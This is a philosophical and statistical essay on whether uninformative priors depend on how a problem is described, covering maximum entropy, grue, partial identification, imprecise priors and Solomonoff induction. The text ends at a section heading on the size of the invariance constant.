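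Johnson and Shore (1983), in *Comments on and correction to "Axiomatic derivation of the principle of maximum entropy"*, corrected an error in the original result. For a discrete list of cases, the axioms do not imply that one should minimise relative entropy, because a rule that ignored the prior and always maximised ordinary entropy would also satisfy them. Coordinate invariance excludes that rule in the continuous version, but on a discrete list a change of coordinates only relabels the cases. Johnson and Shore therefore added an axiom that the prior should not change if it already satisfies the new constraints.

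Jaeger questions a different assumption, that the constraints contain everything we know. Suppose someone tells us that a biased coin has a probability of heads between 0.6 and 0.9. Maximum entropy gives 0.6, the value closest to 1/2. But whoever reported the range probably tossed the coin many times, saw about 75% heads and added a margin of error, so 0.75 is a better estimate. Or suppose we hear that one party in a two-party election has at least 5% of the vote and the other at least 55%. Maximum entropy gives the smaller party 45%. If these figures come from a partial count of 60% of the votes, the smaller party has about 8% of those counted so far, which is a more sensible forecast.

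One rule averages all the distributions that satisfy the constraints, treating them as equally likely, and gives 0.75 for the coin. But this average depends on the vocabulary in a way that maximum entropy does not. If we add the proposition that the coin is a quarter, with no information about whether it is, the average falls to about 0.73. Maximum entropy still gives 0.6, because the new proposition divides every case in two.

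## Is dependence on language a defect?

Halpern and Koller showed that a rule whose answers stay the same under every faithful translation cannot have most of the properties people want from default probabilities. Their result does not settle whether depending on language is a defect. Among defenders of maximum entropy, Jeff Paris denies that it depends on language, while the philosopher Jon Williamson accepts that it does and thinks it should.

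### Paris and the missing knowledge

In the 1980s Paris and Alena Vencovská asked how a computer should fill the gaps in what medical experts had told it. They wrote down principles that any sensible method should satisfy, and found that only maximum entropy satisfies them all. Unlike Shore and Johnson, they did not assume that the method maximises or minimises anything.

Jaeger lists four of these principles, which are roughly as follows. Under irrelevant information, facts about an unconnected subject should not change a conclusion. Under independence, two subjects count as independent if nothing known connects them. Under relativization, information about what happens if it rains, for example, should not affect what one expects if it stays dry. Under obstinacy, learning something one already believes should change nothing.

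Paris (2014), in *What You See Is What You Get*, defends the last principle with a coin. Someone who knows nothing about the coin gives heads a probability of 1/2, and so already believes that heads is at least as likely as tails. Adding that belief to the premises leaves the maximum entropy answer at 1/2. Critics prefer 3/4, the middle of the range from 1/2 to 1 that the new premise allows, as Jaeger did for a similar coin. Paris replies that 3/4 may be a good estimate of an objective chance, but maximum entropy gives a degree of belief. In a race between two unknown horses, B and W, there is no true chance to estimate, and someone who already gives them even odds learns nothing new from "B is at least as likely to win as W". This reply is convincing if the premise only restates what the person already believes. If a bookmaker volunteers the premise, the bookmaker's doing so is also evidence,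 and Paris accepts that it can matter how someone learned something.

Paris understands the charge of language dependence as the claim that maximum entropy gives two answers when the same knowledge is written in two ways. He replies that the knowledge is not the same. He discusses an example from Seidenfeld, in which someone describes the throw of an ordinary die by the number on top and by whether that number is less than, equal to or greater than the total on the one or two side faces in view. Only 14 combinations are possible. A 1 on top is always less than the total, so it appears in only one combination, while every other number appears in two or three. If the list of 14 combinations is the only premise, maximum entropy gives a 1 a probability of 1/14 instead of 1/6.

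Paris objects that critics leave the symmetry of the die out of the premises when they list 14 cases, then use it to ridicule the conclusion. He points out that the same premises give a sensible answer if the 14 cases are instead the faces of a 14-sided solid about which nothing else is known. The probability of face 1 should then be 1/14, and grouping the other faces so that there are six cases gives a silly answer. For the original die, he argues that anyone who thinks the comparisons with the side faces are relevant should include the matching comparisons for every way of renumbering the faces, which brings the answer back to 1/6.

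The repair works because the six faces of a die are alike, but *colourful* and *colourless* are not. Adding the definition of *colourful* as "red, blue or green" to the premises still leaves its probability at 7/8, and the problem gives no reason to balance this by dividing *colourless* into shades too. Paris leaves such decisions to the user. In his view, someone who thinks that the 14 views sum up everything relevant about the die should answer 1/14 and not blame maximum entropy. He also admits that he has only a "gut feeling" to justify leaving facts about his dog out of a problem about a polyhedron. So the dependence remains, but it now lies in the choice of premises.

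This also explains how Paris and the impossibility theorems can both be right. Maximum entropy probabilities stay the same when we add a word that the premises do not mention, since the word divides every state equally. They also stay the same under any reshuffling of the states that leaves the premises unchanged. For example, if we know only that two propositions have a 1/3 probability of both being true, the other three combinations are interchangeable and get 2/9 each. Halpern and Koller's theorems use a stronger requirement, because a faithful translation may divide the states unequally. Such a translation only has to preserve logical relations, whereas Paris requires the descriptions to cover everything relevant that the person knows, including facts about symmetry.

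### Does a language carry evidence?

A person who learns new words can carry old beliefs over, and Williamson's *Bayesianism and Language Change* (2003) develops formal tools for this. But Williamson concedes, and Paris denies, that maximum entropy can give two people different probabilities for what an onlooker recognises as the same proposition if they start with different vocabularies and no other information. Williamson thinks it should, because a language reflects what its speakers have learned about the world. A community with dozens of words for snow, for example, probably lives somewhere snowy. If beliefs should depend on background knowledge, and a language is a kind of background knowledge, then we should not want beliefs to be independent of language.

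The philosopher Colin Howson used the following example as a criticism. We know that exactly two things exist, and we want the probability that at least one has the property Q. In a language with no names, we can only say how many things have Q. The possibilities are 0, 1 and 2, and if they are equally likely, the probability is 2/3. A language with the names *a* and *b*, which may refer to the same thing, has eight equally likely possibilities. Something has Q in six of them, so the probability is 3/4. Williamson replies that the first language suits bosons, which physicists cannot tell apart even in principle, and the second suits classical particles, which one could name. The choice of language therefore expresses a belief about whether the two things are distinguishable.

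However, physicists learned from experiments how to count bosons and chose their descriptions to match. Many vocabularies developed for other reasons. English has hundreds of names for dog breeds and few everyday names for kinds of ant, because dog owners need the names. Assigning equal probability to every named kind would make the next animal in a garden almost certain to be a dog. A large vocabulary can indicate that something is common or that people care about it, and maximum entropy treats both cases the same way.

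Williamson is also untroubled when the rule leaves more than one answer, as it can with infinitely many possibilities. If nothing favours one answer over another, he sees no harm in choosing freely, and he regards objectivity as a matter of degree. Shackel and Rowbottom object that this gives up the meaning of "objective", a word Jaynes used to distinguish himself from subjective Bayesians such as Savage. They write that without a substantial theory to explain it, non-uniqueness is "a polite term for inconsistency", but they leave the full argument for another occasion.

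The charge of inconsistency is too strong against Williamson's view of language, since each person has one language and one set of probabilities. But Shackel and Rowbottom are right that Jaynes wanted more than this. Williamson could reply that people with different languages have different information. Testing that reply would require stating what information each language gives its speakers, in a form that could constrain probabilities. Williamson acknowledges that this has yet to be done. If it were done, the information could go into the premises, and there would be less reason to let the choice of language influence the result.

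### Grue

Nelson Goodman's mid-twentieth-century puzzle about induction shows that learning from evidence also depends on language. Given some future date, an object is *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before that date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. If we expect emeralds to keep being green, we should predict that one first examined after the date will be green, but if we expect them to keep being grue, we should predict that it will be blue.

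Laplace's formula does not help us choose between *green* and *grue*. Suppose that emeralds can only be green or blue and that people have examined ten, all green. Someone who applies the formula to *green* gives the next emerald an 11/12 probability of being green. Someone who applies it to *grue* from the same evidence gives the next emerald an 11/12 probability of being grue, so after the date its probability of being green is only 1/12.

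*Grue* looks contrived to us because its definition mentions a date. But if we define *bleen* by swapping the two colours, then *green* and *blue* would look just as contrived to a person who grew up with *grue* and *bleen*. That person would have to define *green* as "grue if first examined before the date, and otherwise bleen".

Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, turns the puzzle into a theorem. Suppose there is an objective relation that holds when some evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It need not involve probabilities, or even rank every pair of hypotheses. Titelbaum considers two conditions:

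- The relation sometimes holds when the evidence and the two hypotheses are logically independent, so that favouring goes beyond what logic guarantees.
- The relation treats properties alike. If swapping some predicates turns each hypothesis into the other and leaves the evidence the same, then the evidence favours neither.

The theorem is that no relation can meet both conditions, provided that there is always a further independent property available to describe things with.

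A small example, adapted from one of Titelbaum's, shows the main idea of the proof. Someone has picked a whole number from 1 to 10, and we learn that it is at most 5. This seems to favour "the number is odd" over "the number is from 4 to 7", because three of the five remaining numbers are odd and only two are in that range. But we can describe the possibilities more finely by splitting the case of 4 into 4H and 4T, according to how an unrelated coin landed. We can then exchange 1 with 4H, 3 with 4T, and 9 with 6, leaving the rest alone. This turns each hypothesis into the other and doesn't change the evidence, so anyone who looks only at the pattern of cases has no reason to favour either hypothesis. Titelbaum's proof balances the cases like this for any evidence and any two hypotheses, and then constructs predicates for which such an exchange is just a swap of words.

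Halpern and Koller's results concern rules that assign probabilities, whereas this result covers any method of judging evidence, including an expert's intuition or a search for the best explanation. Any method that ever goes beyond logic must treat some properties as special before it receives any evidence. The evidence can't identify those properties, because whether it favours *green* or *grue* as the special property is itself a question about what evidence favours, and answering that question already requires a list of special properties. Adjusting the list and one's judgements together until they fit doesn't help, because either different starting points lead to different results or the procedure was biased towards certain properties all along.

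### What remains for objective support

Titelbaum leaves three positions open. The boldest is that we can know by reason alone which properties are special. He doubts this, because properties that once seemed fundamental often turned out not to be. *Odourless* may have seemed a natural category for most of history, but the chemicals that humans can smell have little in common. Aristotelian physics held that lifeless things naturally move in straight lines below the Moon and in circles above it, a law that depends on location much as the definition of *grue* depends on time.

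Another possibility is that some properties are special and evidence does objectively favour some hypotheses, but nobody can tell when. Titelbaum has no decisive argument against this, though it fits poorly with the history of science. Supporters of Copernicus had mistaken ideas about the basic categories of astronomy, yet they seem to have recognised that the evidence favoured their view.

Titelbaum prefers to make evidential support relative to something about the person, such as a native language, a scientific tradition or a prior. Two people with the same evidence may then reasonably disagree, although each still has rules to follow. Defenders of maximum entropy tell scientists to use the scientific language they already have. Titelbaum agrees, but points out that past experiments do not fully determine that language. When Antoine Lavoisier introduced the word *oxygen*, chemists were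 disputing whether to describe combustion in terms of *oxygen* or *phlogiston*, so telling them to use the language of science would not have settled which term to use.

### Indifference about causes

Michael Huemer, in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009), uses the order of explanation to choose the special variables. Causes help to explain their effects, and parts help to explain wholes. When two ways of dividing up the possibilities compete, he gives equal probabilities to the possibilities that explain the others.

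In one of Huemer's examples, someone draws a marble from a bag that contains only red, blue or green marbles, and makes sure a lamp is on if the marble is red and off otherwise. Indifference between on and off gives a probability of 1/2 that the lamp is on, while indifference among the three colors gives 1/3. The draw determines whether the lamp is on, so Huemer answers 1/3, which is surely right.

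He uses the same reasoning for a driver, Sue, who covered 100 miles in between one and two hours. If the time is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, the probability that the trip took at most an hour and a half is 1/2. If the average speed is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 100 miles per hour, the probability is

(100 − 66.7) / (100 − 50) = 2/3

Huemer chooses 2/3, because over a fixed distance the speed causes the duration. But if Sue had an appointment and drove as fast as she needed to, the time available explains the speed, and the same principle gives 1/2. The puzzle gives no reason for her speed. The tile factory puzzle has a similar gap, since the staff might set a machine to a side length or start from a measured amount of clay. Smithson, in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, finds it unclear how Huemer's principle applies to a well-known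 puzzle about a cube factory.

When the order of explanation is unknown, Huemer advises indifference between theories about it. Smithson describes Huemer's example, in which psychologists find that certain emotions and political beliefs go together but do not know whether the emotions cause the beliefs, the beliefs cause the emotions, or the match is a coincidence. Suppose there are two emotions and three beliefs, and everyone observed so far was angry exactly when they held the first belief. If emotions cause beliefs, indifference about emotions gives a probability of 1/2 that the next person is angry. If beliefs cause emotions, indifference about beliefs gives 1/3. If the match is a coincidence, we can apply indifference to the emotions directly, which again gives 1/2. Averaging over the three theories with equal weights, before updating those weights on any observations, gives 4/9.

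That result depends on listing three theories. The list leaves out the possibility that something else causes both the emotion and the belief, and adding it would change the weights. Smithson finds the same difficulty in Huemer's treatment of the laws of nature. Huemer gives equal probability to deterministic laws, probabilistic laws and "Humean" laws, which merely summarise what happens. Humean laws then have a probability of 1/3, but this rises to 1/2 if we first divide the probability equally between Humean and non-Humean laws.

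Whether laws govern events or only summarize them affects how much we can learn from experience. If laws govern events, an unknown chance of success helps explain the successes, so Huemer spreads probability evenly over the chance. This gives Laplace's formula, and after 98 successes in a row the probability of another is 0.99. If laws are only summaries, the events help explain the laws, so every sequence of results gets the same probability. The probability of another success then stays at 1/2 however many we have seen. Huemer takes this as a reason to reject the Humean view that laws are only summaries.

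Smithson argues that even believing in governing chances is not enough to justify induction. The chance of success might be constant forever, or it might be constant until the latest observation and zero from then on. Both hypotheses fit everything seen so far equally well, so if they start out equally probable, they stay equally probable. After a long run of successes, the probability of one more is therefore close to 1/2. The second hypothesis resembles *grue*, and the order of explanation does not exclude it, because both hypotheses are about the same kind of law.

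### Natural properties

Many philosophers would reject both *grue* and the suddenly vanishing chance as unnatural. The idea comes from David Lewis, who distinguished natural properties such as mass and charge from contrived ones. According to Bhogal's *The Package Deal Account of Naturalness*, Lewis thought we need the distinction to understand induction, laws, causation and much else. Bradley (2020), in *Naturalness as a Constraint on Priors*, proposes that more natural hypotheses should have higher prior probabilities.

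Assigning numerical priors requires more than a list of natural properties. According to Avni (2024), in *Indistinguishability as a constraint on priors*, Bradley's method depends on how simply one can describe each possible world in a language whose predicates stand for natural properties. Avni objects that this requires a measure of how simple a description is, and that finding one is arguably an unsolved problem. The restriction to natural predicates is essential because, as the 2022 blog post *On Gomez Sanchez on naturalness and laws* points out, suitably contorted predicates can make any system of laws as simple as one likes.

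One possibility raised in the same post is that a property is natural if people in our situation find it simple and easy to work with. Priors would then depend on human psychology, which is close to Titelbaum's preferred position. If naturalness is instead a fact about the world, Titelbaum asks how anyone could find out which properties are natural, since evidence cannot identify them without a prior list.

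Appealing to naturalness also helps less with the continuous puzzles than with *grue*, because length and area are both ordinary physical quantities, as are speed and duration. Someone with a complete list of the natural properties would still have to decide whether to spread probability evenly over the tiles' side lengths or over their areas.

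## When does the choice of description stop mattering?

If side length and area lead to the same prediction, there is no need to decide which is the natural variable. The predictions can agree because of the quantity being predicted, or because the data overwhelm the prior.

### Predictions that the constraints guarantee

Grünwald interprets maximum entropy as a strategy in a game. One player, whom game theorists call Nature, picks a distribution P* that satisfies the known constraints. The other player knows only the constraints and announces a distribution P. An outcome x then occurs, and the second player loses

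−log [P(x)/m(x)]

where m is the base measure. This logarithmic loss is small when P made the outcome likely. The maximum entropy distribution relative to m has the lowest expected loss in the worst case.

The maximum entropy distribution minimizes the worst-case expected loss because of its exponential form. With one constraint, P(x) = m(x) exp(λf(x))/Z, so the loss is log Z − λf(x). The constraint fixes the average of f at F, so the expected loss is log Z − λF for every P* that satisfies the constraint. Any other announcement has a higher expected loss when P* is the maximum entropy distribution, because announcing P* itself minimizes the expected loss.

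For Jaynes's die with an average of 4.5, the expected loss is 1.61. Suppose the die shows only fours and fives, equally often. The player gave those faces probabilities of 0.165 and 0.240, far below the true 0.5 each, but the average loss is still 1.61. Grünwald also describes the game as a lottery. If a ticket on each face pays six times its price, a gambler who always divides all their money in the maximum entropy proportions will multiply it by about 1.2 per throw in the long run. This holds for any die that averages 4.5.

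In the lottery, the odds determine the base measure. In Grünwald's example with outcomes 1, 2 and 3, maximum entropy gave outcome 1 a probability of 1/3 or 1/2, depending on whether one distinguished 2 from 3. If a ticket on "2 or 3" pays as much as a ticket on 1, the cautious gambler splits the money equally between them. If it pays half as much, the cautious gambler puts a third of the money on 1. Each answer is a good strategy for a different lottery. A gambler can look up the odds to see which applies, but someone who only wants to know how likely outcome 1 is has no odds to look up.

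Grünwald therefore grades the uses of a maximum entropy distribution. The safest predictions are correct for every distribution that fits the constraints. This happens exactly when the predicted quantity is a constant plus multiples of the constrained quantities. For example, if the mean is constrained to 4.5 spots and someone receives two dollars per spot, the expected payment is nine dollars. That calculation doesn't require maximum entropy, but the expected logarithmic loss is a less obvious case. A weaker grade covers predictions that are right on average over a broader group of cases. Below that are predictions that are the same for every base measure under consideration but may be wrong. Grünwald advises against using any prediction that changes with the base measure.

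The probability of a six on the next throw is in this lowest grade unless there is a reason to weight the faces equally. Maximum entropy gives 0.347, but a die that averages 4.5 could show a six with any probability from 0 to 0.7. If every base measure is allowed, the only trustworthy predictions are those that the constraints entail, as in Halpern and Koller's theorems.

Grünwald makes the base measure flat over the values of the constrained quantity, so predictions that depend only on that quantity are the same in every description. The proof covers finite lists of cases, but the idea extends naturally to the tile factory. The factory reported an average side, so the base measure would be flat over sides, and people who work with areas would also get a probability of 0.393 for a side below half a metre. However, the result then depends on which average the factory reports.

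The guarantee also requires that any mixture of two permitted distributions be permitted. Suppose we know only that the probability of an event is either 0.1 or 0.95. Maximum entropy picks 0.1 because it is closer to 1/2. If the true probability is 0.95, the expected loss is 2.19, compared with 0.69 for a prediction of 1/2. Grünwald prefers 1/2 here. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* extends the game to a more general setting, and acknowledges that maximum entropy still conflicts with conditioning there.

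### When data overwhelm the prior

The philosopher Seamus Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, uses a family of priors for coin tossing that shows how the prior loses its influence. After h heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

(γλ + h)/(λ + n) = [n/(n + λ)] × (h/n) + [λ/(n + λ)] × γ

Here γ is the probability of heads before any tosses, and λ acts like a number of imaginary tosses. The prediction is a weighted average of the observed frequency and γ, and the weight on γ shrinks as n grows. Laplace's flat prior has γ = 1/2 and λ = 2, while the Jeffreys prior has γ = 1/2 and λ = 1.

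| Tosses | Heads | Flat prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.667 | 0.682 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.045 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 |

After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the two priors give the same chance of heads on the next toss to three decimals. After n tosses with no heads, they give 1/(n + 2) and 0.5/(n + 1), and the ratio between these approaches 2 as n grows. Other descriptions widen the gap. For example, a prior that is flat in the cube root of the chance of heads gives about 0.0003 after 1,000 tosses without a head, a third of Laplace's figure.

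A difference of 0.0005 is negligible for a bet on one toss. But if a head stands for a catastrophe that has never happened and would cost a billion dollars, the expected cost of the next trial is about $1 million under the flat prior and $500,000 under the Jeffreys prior. The gap between the priors is also larger for many future tosses than for one. After 1,000 tosses without a head, the probability of at least one in the next 1,000 is 0.50 under the flat prior and 0.29 under the Jeffreys prior. After a million tosses without a head, the probabilities for the next million are still about 0.50 and 0.29.

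The general reason that priors wash out is clearest in terms of odds. For two hypotheses A and B and independent observations xᵢ, Bayes' rule gives

log posterior odds = log prior odds + Σ log [P(xᵢ | A)/P(xᵢ | B)]

If A is true, the expected value of each term in the sum is the relative entropy between the two hypotheses' predictions. This is positive unless the predictions are identical, so the sum grows with the data while the prior odds stay fixed. If one person's prior odds are 32 times another's, their posterior odds will also differ by a factor of 32, however much data they share. But this factor hardly affects the probabilities once both people's odds are above a billion to one.

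This only works if the prior gives some probability to the true value or, when the parameter is continuous, to every interval around it. Applying maximum entropy to whole sequences of tosses violates this condition because it gives every sequence the same probability, as Huemer's Humean view did, which amounts to being certain that the coin is fair. No number of tosses can therefore correct for the choice to describe the problem in terms of sequences instead of chances.

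In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that if two people agree about which events have probability zero, each should be certain that their predictions will eventually converge, even for events far in the future. Convergence can still fail on sequences to which both give probability zero. For example, the flat and Jeffreys priors both give an endless run of tails a probability of zero, and on that sequence their predictions for long stretches of future tosses never converge.

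Convergence can also fail when the number of unknowns grows along with the data, as in Berger's example of the laboratory scale.

### Quantities the data do not identify

More data also cannot help if two hypotheses predict exactly the same observations, because every term in the sum is then zero. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) uses the example of a disease survey with missing results. Suppose 15% of the people in the sample test positive, 45% test negative and 40% refuse the test. If s is the share of refusers who are ill, the prevalence of the disease is

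0.15 + 0.40 × s

Even a survey of the whole country would show only that the prevalence is between 15% and 55%. Statisticians call such a quantity partially identified. If the prevalence among refusers is the same as among the people tested, the overall prevalence is 15/60, or 25%. A flat prior for s, the share of refusers who have the condition, gives an expected prevalence of 35%, while a prior that is flat in √s gives 28%. Testing more people does not change these differences unless some refusers agree to be tested.

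In general, let φ stand for everything the data can determine, such as the three percentages in the survey, and θ for the quantity of interest. The probability of the data depends only on φ, so

p(φ, θ | data) = p(φ | data) × p(θ | φ)

The last factor is a prior that the data never revise. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) explains that the data locate the region of possible answers and the prior determines the probabilities within it. *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) shows that Bayesian intervals eventually exclude parts of this region. In the disease survey, a flat prior for s gives a 90% interval from 17% to 53%, even though no data rule out 16%. Moon and Schorfheide recommend publishing the whole region and the unrevised prior alongside such intervals.

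Economists face this problem when they estimate the effects of interest rates. The data show how unexpected movements in interest rates, inflation and output are correlated, but many combinations of causal effects would produce the same correlations. A rotation turns any of these combinations into another, and the usual method gives all rotations equal probability. With two variables, a rotation is an angle α, and an individual effect is proportional to cos α. Rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, the effect x has the density 1/(π√(1 − x²)), the same shape as Bertrand's distances when the ends of the chord were spread evenly. The probability that x is within 0.1 of either limit is 29%, compared with 10% if x itself had a flat prior.

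The economists Christiane Baumeister and James Hamilton criticised this prior, putting the results of nearly a hundred prominent studies in doubt. In a model of the US economy, they found that output seemed more likely to rise than fall after an increase in interest rates, and they blamed the prior over rotations for this result. In *Uniform Priors for Impulse Responses*, Arias, Rubio-Ramírez and Waggoner (2025) defend the prior by proving that it is the only one that makes the joint prior over all the effects uniform. This is consistent with the criticism, because whether the prior is flat depends on whether one describes the effects jointly or one at a time. Similarly, points spread evenly around a circle crowd towards the left and right edges when one considers only their horizontal positions.

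Arias, Rubio-Ramírez and Waggoner gave a different explanation for the odd result about output in *Inference Based on Scale, Label, and Economic Restrictions* (July 2026). Baumeister and Hamilton had kept only the cases in which interest rates rise, and unexpected movements in rates and output are positively correlated in the data. When Arias and colleagues set that correlation to zero, output became equally likely to rise or fall. This shows that the prior did not cause the asymmetry but, as they acknowledge, the data still do not update the prior over rotations.

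Inoue and Kilian (2025), in *The Conventional Impulse Response Prior in VAR Models with Sign Restrictions*, argue that if economic assumptions narrow the region of possible effects enough, the choice of prior within that region has little influence. They urge caution when the region is wide and the prior doesn't match the researcher's beliefs. They also recommend simulating the prior that a method implies for each effect, so that readers can judge it.

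### Reporting a range

A researcher who cannot justify a single prior can repeat the calculation with several, which statisticians call sensitivity analysis. Another option is to start from a conclusion and work out which assumptions would support it. In the disease survey, the prevalence is below 30% as long as fewer than 37.5% of the refusers are ill, and readers can judge whether that is plausible. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) develops this approach and notes that putting a prior on how badly an assumption fails would generally make the results depend on the choice of prior again, even with unlimited data.

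Raffaella Giacomini and Toru Kitagawa proposed keeping one prior for what the data can determine and using every possible prior for the rest. For the disease survey, the expected prevalence could then be anything from 15% to 55%. According to *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026), such checks on economic models have sometimes shown that much of the apparent information came from the part of the prior that the data had not revised. A range can still guide decisions, and *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) evaluates policies by their worst expected loss over all these priors.

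One can go further and represent a person's beliefs by a set of priors, update each by Bayes' rule, and report the lowest and highest results. Seamus Bradley supports this approach by arguing that a set, such as Peter Walley's for the bag of marbles, can treat categories alike under both a coarse and a fine description, which no single prior can do.

Including every prior, which might seem most cautious, leaves the range of probabilities for heads on the next toss at 0 to 1 however the earlier tosses land, because some priors make tails almost certain after a head and others make the earlier tosses irrelevant. *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, I. First results* (2022) calls updating this set "practically useless".

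Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* shows that removing the perverse priors is not enough. Suppose the set contains only priors from the γ and λ family, all of which learn from experience. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, almost everyone would put the probability of heads near 1/2. But a prior with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1,000,000 still gives 0.8996, and for any other value between 0 and 1, some prior in the set gives that value.

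Vallinder proves that excluding priors with extreme starting probabilities does not help, as the philosopher James Joyce had suggested it might, without endorsing the idea. If the starting probabilities cover the range from 0.25 to 0.75, the updated ones still cover that whole range after any amount of evidence, because λ has no upper limit. Vallinder gives an example of a restriction that he says would allow learning, which is to limit the ratio γ/(1 − γ). But this also limits only the starting probabilities, so his theorem rules it out.

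Bradley's solution is to cap λ. A cap of s gives the same range as Walley's formula. With a cap of 2, 500 heads in 1,000 tosses give a range from 0.499 to 0.501, and no heads in 1,000 tosses give a range from 0 to 0.002. The second range includes the answers from both the flat and Jeffreys priors. Because its lower limit is zero, the tosses cannot determine how many times likelier one rare event is than another.

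Vallinder mainly criticizes Joyce's view that people should keep every prior compatible with their evidence, which means nearly every prior before there is any evidence. Vallinder concludes that the range for any proposition would then stay at 0 to 1 unless the evidence logically proved or refuted it. A cap on λ avoids this by excluding priors that the evidence does not rule out, which Joyce's view forbids. Bradley sees the cap as expressing how willing a person is to risk jumping to conclusions. That is a reasonable answer for someone who uses sets of priors to avoid depending on vocabulary. The cap is still a choice, but if it is set at s, the range for the predicted probability after n tosses has width s/(n + s), so the effect of the cap shrinks with every toss.

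Sets of priors have another drawback, which statisticians call dilation. Suppose 90% of patients recover from an illness, and a blood test might be related to recovery, but nobody knows how. Some of the distributions that fit these facts make recovery certain after a positive result, and others make it impossible. Updating the whole set on a positive result widens the probability of recovery from 0.9 to anything from 0 to 1, and a negative result does the same. In *Safe Probability*, Grünwald (2016) suggests ignoring the test and continuing to use 0.9. For a decision whose losses depend only on whether the patient recovers, this gives the right expected loss whatever the relation between the test and recovery. It may give the wrong one if the losses also depend on the test result, for example if an insurer offers different terms to patients who test positive.

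## Does measuring simplicity by program length help?

In the early 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a single prior over every hypothesis that a computer program can express, with more weight on those with shorter programs. The choice of variables then becomes a choice of programming language. With enough data, that choice hardly affects predictions, but it can enormously change the initial odds between two hypotheses and can permanently change how an agent behaves.

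### Complexity and random programs

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits x, named after the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, is the length of the shortest program that prints x:

K_U(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here |p| is the number of bits in the program p, and U is the reference machine, a universal computer that can simulate any other. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it.

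Solomonoff's prior comes from feeding the machine random bits, as if someone wrote its programs by tossing a fair coin. The probability that the input begins with a particular program p is 2^(−|p|), so the probability of the output x is

P_U(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p that print x

No program may be the beginning of another, so the machine can tell where a program ends. A random input then begins with at most one program, and the probabilities add up to no more than 1.

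The shortest program for x contributes 2^(−K(x)) to this sum. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) gives the standard result that the whole sum is within a constant factor of that term. In practice, people often give each hypothesis a weight of 2^(−K).

### Where maximum entropy comes in

The fair coin gives all 2ⁿ inputs of n bits the same probability, which is the maximum entropy distribution over them. A program of length ℓ begins 2^(n−ℓ) of these inputs, so a 10-bit program begins one in 1,024 and a 15-bit program one in 32,768. Solomonoff's prior therefore gives every input the same probability, but it gives outputs with short programs a higher probability because more inputs lead to them. The machine determines which inputs lead to which output, much as the vocabulary determined how many states counted as *colourful*.

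Maximum entropy also gives exponential weights if we apply it to the programs themselves. If we know only the average program length, Jaynes's formula gives a program of length ℓ a probability proportional to exp(−λℓ). The average determines how fast the probabilities fall as length increases. If there is one program of each length 1, 2, 3 and so on, an average length of 2 gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, while an average of 3 makes each probability two thirds of the one before.

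Solomonoff's weights halve with each extra bit of program length. A universal machine has so many long programs that the average length under these weights is infinite. Maximizing entropy with a fixed, finite average length gives weights that fall by more than half with each bit, and these approach Solomonoff's weights as the average grows. Fixing the average length therefore explains why the weights fall exponentially, but not why they fall by exactly half per bit.

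Any probability distribution over infinitely many programs must favor short programs to some extent, because at most 1,000 programs can have a probability of 0.001 or more, and every sufficiently long program must have less. This does not tell us which of two particular programs should have more. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, add that any prior is a preference for simplicity in some language. Such a language gives a hypothesis with probability 1/8 a 3-bit name, a hypothesis with probability 1/1,024 a 10-bit name, and so on. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) acknowledges that adopting Solomonoff's prior replaces an arbitrary choice of prior with an arbitrary choice of machine and encoding.

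### The invariance theorem

The usual reply is that the choice of machine makes only a limited difference. If U is a universal machine and V is any other machine, there is a constant c such that

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c for every x

Because U is universal, there is a string v that makes it imitate V, so that U(vp) = V(p) for every program p. Solomonoff called v the "translation instructions", and a programmer would call it an interpreter for V. If p is the shortest program for x on V, then v followed by p is a program for x on U. Its length is K_V(x) + |v|, so the theorem holds with c = |v|, which does not depend on x.

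If V is universal too, the same argument works in the other direction, so the two complexities never differ by more than the length of the longer interpreter. An additive difference in complexity becomes a multiplicative difference in probability. The probability that random bits begin with v is 2^(−c), and U then behaves exactly like V on the remaining bits, so P_U(x) is at least 2^(−c) × P_V(x).

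This settles the question for long-run prediction. Let ξ be a mixture that gives each computable hypothesis ν a weight of 2^(−K(ν)). For any sequence of observations x, the mixture's probability ξ(x) is at least 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x). Taking logarithms gives

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ ν(x) + K(ν)

The left side is the total logarithmic loss from predicting with the mixture. It exceeds the loss from predicting with ν by at most K(ν) bits, however long the sequence is. If the true hypothesis takes 100 bits on one machine and 120 on another, the extra loss is at most 100 bits with the first machine and 120 with the second. Over a million predictions, these limits average 0.00010 and 0.00012 bits per prediction.

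The theorem is much less useful for setting the odds between two hypotheses. Suppose A and B both take 100 bits on one machine, but on another machine, A still takes 100 bits and B takes only 80. Switching to the second machine changes the odds on B from even to about a million to one (2²⁰). Returning to even odds takes 20 bits of evidence, meaning observations about a million times more probable under A than under B. For example, if A is that a coin has two heads and B is that it is fair, this takes 20 heads in a row.

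If A also became 20 bits longer, the odds would shift by a factor of about a trillion. More generally, *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that changing machines can multiply a hypothesis's normalised weight by as much as 4^c. It also bounds the average error of predictors that approximate one machine's prior but receive data drawn from another's. The bound has the same form as when the machines match, but its constants can be very large because they grow exponentially with the length of the interpreter.

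### How large is the constant?

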